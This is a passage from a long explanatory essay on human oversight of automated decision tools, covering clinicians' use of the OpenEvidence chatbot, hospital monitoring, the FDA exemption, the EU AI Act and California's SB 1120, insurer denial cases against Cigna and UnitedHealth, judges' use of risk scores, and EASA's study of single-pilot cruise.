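The number of references makes thorough checking unrealistic. Lotan and colleagues' figures imply 33 citations per answer. At one minute each, a doctor would need over half an hour to open them all. A short quotation beside each claim would be quicker to check, but *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on questions about clinical guidelines and found that the quotes often failed to support every detail of the claim.

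No published study seems to have measured how often doctors open the sources a chatbot cites. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they did so only when a result was unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. One emergency physician said she usually opened them.

Checking only surprising answers is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses mistakes that the doctor and the AI share. A doctor who wrongly remembers that a drug is safe in kidney disease will open the source and learn of her mistake if the AI warns against the drug, but if the AI is wrong too, nothing surprises her and she prescribes it. Her checks therefore protect patients mainly against AI errors she would have been unlikely to make herself. The systematic review also found that OpenEvidence more often reinforced doctors' decisions than changed them,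 which is harmless only if those decisions were right.

### Whether unrecorded reading counts as oversight

A doctor who reads an answer, judges it and then decides is exercising human oversight. If she does this for every answer before acting, it amounts to per-case review. But the oversight isn't demonstrable, because the patient's record usually shows only her decision. An inspector can't tell whether she read three papers, skimmed a summary or never used AI.

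Nobody records which textbook pages a doctor reads, but there is more reason to save a chatbot's answers. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and its maker keeps changing the software, so nobody can reconstruct what the doctor saw without a saved copy. A textbook page is the same for every reader, and anyone can look it up later.

OpenEvidence has the questions doctors ask, while the hospital has the data on treatment and its results. The JAMA researchers had only the company's data, so they could describe what doctors asked but not whether the answers were right or what the doctors did next. Linking the two sets of data would make real audits possible, but it would require patients' data to pass between the hospital and the company, and OpenEvidence spread partly because it avoided that.

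In July 2026, OpenEvidence began to grade the strength of the published evidence behind each answer, arguing that this deserves more trust than reviewers who approve answers behind closed doors. The grades help a doctor see when an answer rests on weak studies, but not whether the AI has misread a strong one. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, an editorial published with the JAMA study likewise argues that a citation doesn't guarantee that the source has been interpreted correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

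### Monitoring in hospitals after launch

Hospitals have more control over software they install themselves, but they may not monitor it closely either. A review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), the source for this finding, is a short news item that doesn't name the review's authors or journal.

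That headline goes too far, because a study may not mention a monitoring system that exists, especially if it is about how a team built the model. Even if the 12 were a random sample and reported everything, up to about 22% of all deployments could plausibly have such a mechanism. Penda, for example, tracked its clinicians' responses to red warnings after launch. But the finding fits the experience of Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, who says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously.

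Some hospital executives no longer expect a person to check everything AI produces. In April 2026, Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information and digital officer, told a conference that a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. He said doctors increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, said that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there aren't enough of them to do the checking.

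In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, from Becker's Hospital Review, both executives talked about capacity, and neither offered a monitoring scheme to replace those checks. Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate before launch how many more clinicians, such as cardiologists, they would need to follow up on an AI's findings. This could prevent long waits, but it wouldn't reveal that the AI had become less accurate.

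Other proposals address accuracy directly. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends tracking both a model's statistical performance and its effect on patients, such as readmissions and deaths. Tracking the effect on patients is expensive because hospitals must link each prediction to what happened later. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University recommends automating regular tests because companies revise language models often. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) argues for real-time monitoring of AI in radiology.

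These methods work for a sepsis model or an image reader, whose outputs the hospital can store, but not for a chatbot on a doctor's own phone. A hospital could ban such chatbots but would struggle to enforce the ban. It could instead provide an approved chatbot that keeps records, as many hospitals are starting to do, although doctors may keep using the one they prefer.

### Whether this acceptance would survive a serious failure

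Doctors have clearly accepted these tools without demonstrable oversight. They may not need oversight to accept a tool as long as they keep control. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak it would be "crazy" to follow its every recommendation, and nothing obliges him to. But the freedom to reject advice can't be sufficient, because doctors were equally free to reject Epic's sepsis alerts, which staff at one health system mostly ignored. Doctors also choose when OpenEvidence gives advice, which may matter more to them than the right to overrule it.

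The other interpretation is that acceptance is fragile because no serious failure has tested it. No death or serious injury traced to OpenEvidence seems to have become public, but that is weak evidence of safety. Each month, clinicians ask it roughly 14 million questions about clinical decisions. If one in 100,000 led to serious harm, about 140 patients would be harmed every month. They would be spread across the country, and most of their records would contain nothing connecting the injury to an AI.

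A public scandal could also bring in patients and jurors, who have had no say so far. Few patients know that their doctor uses the tool. In a 2023 Pew poll cited by TechTarget, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their clinician depended on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Mock jurors have been harsher on doctors who did not form their own view before consulting AI, and a doctor with no record of her reasoning would find it hard to show that she had done so.

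Bad news about a tool doesn't always stop people from using it. Many health care organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after researchers showed that it performed poorly. But replacing hospital software takes effort, whereas a doctor can stop using a free app immediately. Hospitals and insurers might also react to bad news more strongly than doctors, by demanding records of AI use that nobody has yet had to keep.

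## Laws that require human review

Some laws address human review of AI, but they use it for different purposes. US device law treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason not to regulate it. The European Union makes human oversight a condition of selling and using high-risk AI. California allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

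In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of such software don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), both from law firms, explain the test. The software must meet all four criteria:

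1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can be about the patient or general, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients or their carers generally still counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, which offers compliance training.
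4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The warning about giving co-trimoxazole to a patient on warfarin meets all four criteria. It names the two drugs and the risk of bleeding, and the doctor can look up the interaction. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed as a device any software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff, partly because a clinician who must act at once has little time to examine the reasoning. Time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Software that reads retinal photographs, such as IDx-DR, fails the first criterion however clear its explanations are.

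In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease, and cited automation bias as a reason. A doctor who sees only one answer can accept it without having to choose between options. Covington reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote.

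The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so a later administration could enforce the rules again without asking Congress.

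Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its guidance. Cooley calls the updates incremental, while *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes "more than minor changes" and calls it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

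Under the fourth criterion, a maker must design the software so that a clinician can check its advice, but nobody has to show that clinicians do so or that checking helps. In experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues, heat maps and citations did not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice, so a doctor who can see the basis for advice may still miss a mistake.

The exemption from FDA clearance is still reasonable for simple tools. Anyone can read a drug-interaction rule, and requiring clearance for each one would cost a great deal and probably catch few errors. The exemption is harder to justify for a language model, which can show its sources but may have interpreted them incorrectly.

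### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. For medical AI, the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

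- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The second duty is weaker than it may appear, because people can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it. Wrong advice from GPT-4o lowered the scores of doctors in Pakistan despite their AI training. A hospital could make its staff aware of the problem with a short course without knowing whether they had become better at catching errors.

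Stopping a system can also be difficult once a service depends on it. If a breast screening programme had cut its readings by the same proportion as the MASAI trial, switching the software off would increase them by about 80%. A manager would be reluctant to use even a working stop button if the programme had not kept enough radiologists to do the extra readings.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't require a person to approve each output. An autonomous system might therefore comply if qualified staff monitored it and could intervene. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no similar requirement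 for reading mammograms.

### What providers and hospitals must record

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the documentation includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs and of the technical features that help users interpret its output. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports and a plan for monitoring performance after launch.

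The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

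Those logs need not show who reviewed an output. Article 12 requires remote biometric identification systems to record who verified the result, but it has no such requirement for medical AI. A hospital's log could therefore show that the software flagged a scan at 10:42 but not whether a doctor opened the scan or changed her mind. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It advises organisations to keep better evidence, including the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

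Six months can also be too short to discover a mistake. An interval cancer may appear up to two years after a woman's mammogram, and a hospital that kept the log for only the minimum period would have deleted it by then. However, the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could require hospitals to keep screening logs for longer.

Even with complete logs, an inspector would still need a way to judge whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. A checklist could confirm that a radiologist had training and an override button, but finding out how many of the software's errors she catches would require a test with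 known errors. The result might not apply to a busier hospital or a new version of the software.

### The moving deadline for medical devices

None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) gives the original dates and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* the new ones:

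| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices that need outside assessment before sale | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit the duties themselves where product law already protects people at least as well. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements it will limit. The Commission may limit Article 14, among others, but not Article 26. A provider could therefore have fewer duties under the AI Act to design for oversight, while the hospital would still have to assign competent overseers.

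A separate European Commission (2025) proposal from December 2025 goes further. It would revise the EU's medical device laws and move them to a different part of the AI Act's annex. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the AI Act would then apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Under the current text, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to products in that part of the annex.

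On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove requirements that duplicate device law, have the Commission propose rules tailored to medical AI, and see health institutions have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December and must then negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states. The outcome is uncertain because, according to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, the Council's preference for keeping both sets of rules prevailed in the Omnibus.

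Baker McKenzie argues that medical device law already has the structures to deal with AI and needs only specific guidance. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both have a stake in the question, since the association's members earn money from testing and the law firm advises manufacturers. Device law requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe before they sell it, but this evidence gives little indication of how a particular hospital will staff the review of the product's output.

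### California's rule on refusing care

California already required a licensed professional to make any health plan's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has explicitly applied this requirement to software. Under the act, an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

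The law lets plans approve care automatically. This makes sense for protecting patients, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a sick person without treatment. Automatic approval also lets insurers save labour on easy cases and use doctors' time on the cases they may refuse.

A plan's software must also base its output on the individual patient, not solely on group data. The plan must review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for a doctor's review or require the plan to measure how often doctors disagree with the software.

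SB 1120 also has limited reach. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal law also governs Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. One of the two disputes that drew the most attention to automated denials concerns Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have applied to it.

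### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong published an investigation of the insurer Cigna for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two weren't on a list of accepted pairs, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records the journalists obtained.

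At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours. If the doctors had spent just two minutes on each, they would have needed 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work by one doctor. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone consider the patient's circumstances, so if the records are accurate, the doctors reviewed the claims in name only. Some of the denials may still have been correct, because some tests have no accepted use for a given diagnosis and a simple list could identify them.

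Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, uses simple sorting technology, not AI, and runs after patients have received treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Not using AI would not exempt such a system from SB 1120, which covers any algorithm or software tool.

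Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case but allowed other claims to proceed, including one that bulk denials conflicted with plan documents that promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge had not decided whether Cigna broke the law.

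### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth is the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay, based on similar past patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. One of the two patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle.

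The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, of 100,000 patients refused care, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be far below 90%, though some of them will have been too ill to appeal.

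Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, employees still made the decisions but risked missing a target when they disagreed with the software. A company could apply this pressure and still comply with a rule that only requires a human to make the decision.

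UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff, families and providers plan care, and says the tool does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and it considers the lawsuit meritless.

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Investigators obtained the figures from the insurers, which makes them stronger evidence than an allegation, but they don't show that the algorithm caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices.

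In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the other two, which were based on the plaintiffs' contracts, in which UnitedHealth had promised that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The ruling, like the one against Cigna, did not settle what role the software had played.

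Medicare has its own rule for these plans. Since 2024, it has told them that they may use an algorithm to help make a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

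Green's first premise is that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Research shows that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, that they defer to it in some cases and wrongly override it in others, and that explanations don't reliably help.

He concludes from this that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

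Green proposes putting the burden of proof on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification. If research showed that people couldn't oversee the tool effectively, the agency could not rely on their oversight to defend it.

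The experiments on doctors support much of Green's first premise. But reviewers can be effective. Radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software, which spared many healthy women further tests. Under Green's proposal, a programme could use such evidence to justify its form of oversight.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, which could make an automated process look like a medical one. But the promise that a doctor would decide also gave patients a reason to sue. Without that promise, Cigna could have argued that the list was its policy. A rule that reviewers often fail to follow may therefore still help patients, if someone can discover the failure and enforce the rule.

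Cost is a more practical objection. Measuring how well one doctor catches errors takes many planted cases, and a rural clinic could not run such a study for every tool it buys. It might then go without helpful software, even though nobody has tested its unaided doctors to the same standard. Providers could do much of the testing and pool results from many clinics, but workload and experience differ between sites, so some local checking would still be needed.

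A study of error rates would also leave out accountability. A patient who is refused an operation may want a doctor who can hear her objection and answer for the decision, even if the doctor's review doesn't reduce errors.

Green's proposal for public approval fits government programmes better than hospitals. People can't choose another welfare agency, and they have a democratic claim to a say in how theirs makes decisions. A public vote on each sepsis alert would be impractical. A regulator or medical board could examine the evidence instead, though officials and doctors may disagree about how much evidence is enough, as they did when Utah waived its prescribing rules.

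### Mandatory and demonstrable oversight

| | US exemption | EU AI Act | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires of people | Nothing, as long as the software lets a clinician check its basis | Competent staff who can monitor, override and stop the system | A licensed professional who decides each denial |
| Records specific to AI | None | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Written policies, and access for inspectors |
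| Proof that reviewers catch errors | Not required | Not explicitly required | Not required |

The American exemption doesn't require oversight. It is based on the assumption that clinicians will check advice if they can, and it removes the software from the oversight of the regulator that could have asked for evidence. SB 1120 does require human review of denials, and its inspection powers could help a regulator discover when that review is nominal. But doctors can satisfy the most visible part of the rule by signing the denials, which Cigna's doctors were already doing.

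EU law comes closest to requiring proof that oversight works. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A strict regulator could read this as requiring providers to test whether reviewers catch errors, but the text is ambiguous. Lawmakers may also exempt medical devices before anyone has to comply.

Regulators could ask for better evidence without requiring a person to review more cases. They could have insurers report how long doctors spend on each denial, how often they reject the software's suggestion and how many denials are reversed on appeal. The public learned of Cigna's average review time of 1.2 seconds only because journalists obtained internal records. But review time is easy to inflate, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. Insurers could also report how doctors perform on planted test cases, which would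 be harder to fake.

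## Judges with risk scores and pilots with automation

American judges and airline pilots also use software but make the final decisions themselves. Researchers have measured how judges respond to computed risk scores. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether an airliner could fly part of its route with one of its two pilots asleep.

### What a risk score predicts

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. A sentencing risk score estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again.

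Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of any new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, which is money a defendant must deposit to go free.

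A high risk score doesn't mean that detention or bail would help. Imai and colleagues point out that the score predicts only what would happen without intervention, so it can't identify which people bail would keep from offending.

### The conditions in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation.

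Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The maker of COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge how it had weighed the facts. He also objected that the scores rest on data about groups, while a sentence should fit the individual. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, gave the state supreme court's answer. The court upheld the sentence but set conditions:

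- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings.

The judge reads in the warnings that the formula is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The judge also reads that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing. Judges may still consider the score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison or set the terms of probation.

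Requiring judges to record their reasons is a step towards demonstrable oversight, but a judge can nearly always find other reasons for the sentence a score suggests. The judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. Nobody can test such a statement, and a judge may not notice the influence of a number she has already seen. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that judges who consider a score must record "a meaningful process of reasoning". Such a record would give an appeal court more to examine, but it wouldn't show what the judge would have done without the score.

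### Scores that judges mostly set aside

The court in Loomis worried that judges would rely on scores too much. In Kentucky, which made scores part of its bail reforms, judges mostly decided for themselves. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had complied with the reform.

Kentucky's judges responded somewhat when the state added a recommendation to the risk score. The state had used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, so judges already had the predictions. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a certain risk level. The economist Alex Albright compared cases on either side of that cut-off, before and after the change, and found that decisions without money bail became 30–40%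 more common near it.

The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk, so better prediction can't explain the change. Albright argues that a mistake does a judge less harm if she was following an official recommendation. Mock jurors likewise judged doctors more favourably when an AI had recommended the same treatment. The increase is compatible with the small rise in releases, because if judges had previously been lenient in 30% of borderline cases, a relative increase of 30–40% would add only 9 to 12 percentage points, and only in those cases.

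Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. These offenders were almost equally risky, so any difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate those who narrowly qualified, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter.

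Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders who qualified. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the change. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because harsher treatment of high scorers offset the leniency towards low scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

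Judges often had a defensible reason to depart from the score. Young people reoffend more and therefore score higher, but courts have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully followed them. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison may accept the forecast and still think prison is undeserved, just as a doctor may depart from standard treatment because of a patient's values.

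Other departures are harder to defend. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. There was no evidence of an increase statewide.

Elections also affect how judges use scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

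### Whether judges' overrides help

The value of an override is hard to measure in bail cases, because researchers can see whether a released defendant offends but not whether a detained one would have. They can address this by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict judges would have detained, and researchers can see whether those defendants offend.

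*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A court might gain by letting only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would need many cases to identify them.

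A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to the software. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether the judge saw the PSA in 1,891 first-arrest cases (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Seeing the PSA reduced the share of cases in which the judge's decision differed from its recommendation from 30.1% to 24.5%.

Accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone who went on to misbehave. They also calculated the range of error rates possible if the PSA had decided alone. For missed court dates and violent offences, the PSA would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. These results are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present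 them as an illustration of their method.

In Utah, by contrast, judges were harsher than the tool. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial there with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The PSA recommended release but the judge required cash bail in 52.7% of cases where judges couldn't see the PSA, and in 46.1% of cases where they could. The published counts imply that, when the PSA recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation still required bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for those who didn't.

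The studies reach different conclusions about judges partly because they cover different courts and tools. The Dane County analysis also treats needless bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, which many voters would not. Both judges and software may have little information that helps them predict reoffending. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in it. The value of doctors' overrides also depends on the task, but doctors can often order another test, while judges have no test for what a defendant will do next year.

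### How aviation tests automation and pilots

Researchers mostly evaluated risk scores after courts had begun to use them. In aviation, a manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before airlines can use an automated system on passenger flights. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. The usual target for a failure that could destroy a large airliner is less than one per billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure.

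Nobody could prove by watching flights that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, because by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often components fail, and they add backup systems. This works for a pump or a sensor, but it is much harder to apply to AI that reads scans or questions patients, because the AI's mistakes depend on the case and there may be no backup whose mistakes are independent of them.

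EASA is surveying people about AI in aviation. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that aviation professionals in an earlier survey accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and the power to intervene, much as doctors do. EASA says public acceptance will not replace technical tests and certification.

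Pilots must practise emergencies in simulators and pass recurrent checks throughout their careers. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and each checks the other's decisions and watches for signs of illness. A doctor who signs AI-drafted prescriptions usually has no colleague beside her checking her decisions and no simulator test to pass.

### One pilot at the controls during cruise

European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers have proposed that one could fly alone during cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not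 be demonstrated". To demonstrate it, the industry would need solutions to several problems:

- **Incapacitation:** Equipment would have to notice a pilot's partial or total incapacity about as well as a colleague does. In one simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average.
- **Cross-checking:** Systems or procedures would have to protect against slips and bad decisions at least as well as a second pilot.
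- **Waking up:** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so airlines would need clear rules on what a newly woken pilot may do or decide.
- **Fatigue and physical needs:** The lone pilot would have to stay alert for up to two and a half hours without leaving the seat, even to use the toilet.

In one of the two simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after a solo period as without one, but few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began.

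The conclusion is that nobody has shown solo cruising to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous. Manufacturers did not share details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. EASA treats the missing evidence as a reason to keep the second pilot, which puts the burden of proof on those who want less oversight, as Ben Green proposes for government algorithms.

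EASA accepts the conclusion for current cockpits but adds that new cockpit technology must first be shown to improve safety in ordinary flights with two pilots. Unlike Utah in its pilot programs for prescribing, EASA has set no number of cases after which it would consider reducing oversight, and it has not promised that crews will ever shrink.

### What manufacturers and pilots' unions say

In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to look into flying with one pilot, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected the technology to be ready in some aircraft by 2025 and worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights with smaller crews. Supporters argue that little happens during cruise, that airlines are short of pilots, and that crews have shrunk before. In the 1950s, a cockpit could also hold a flight engineer, a navigator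 and a radio operator.

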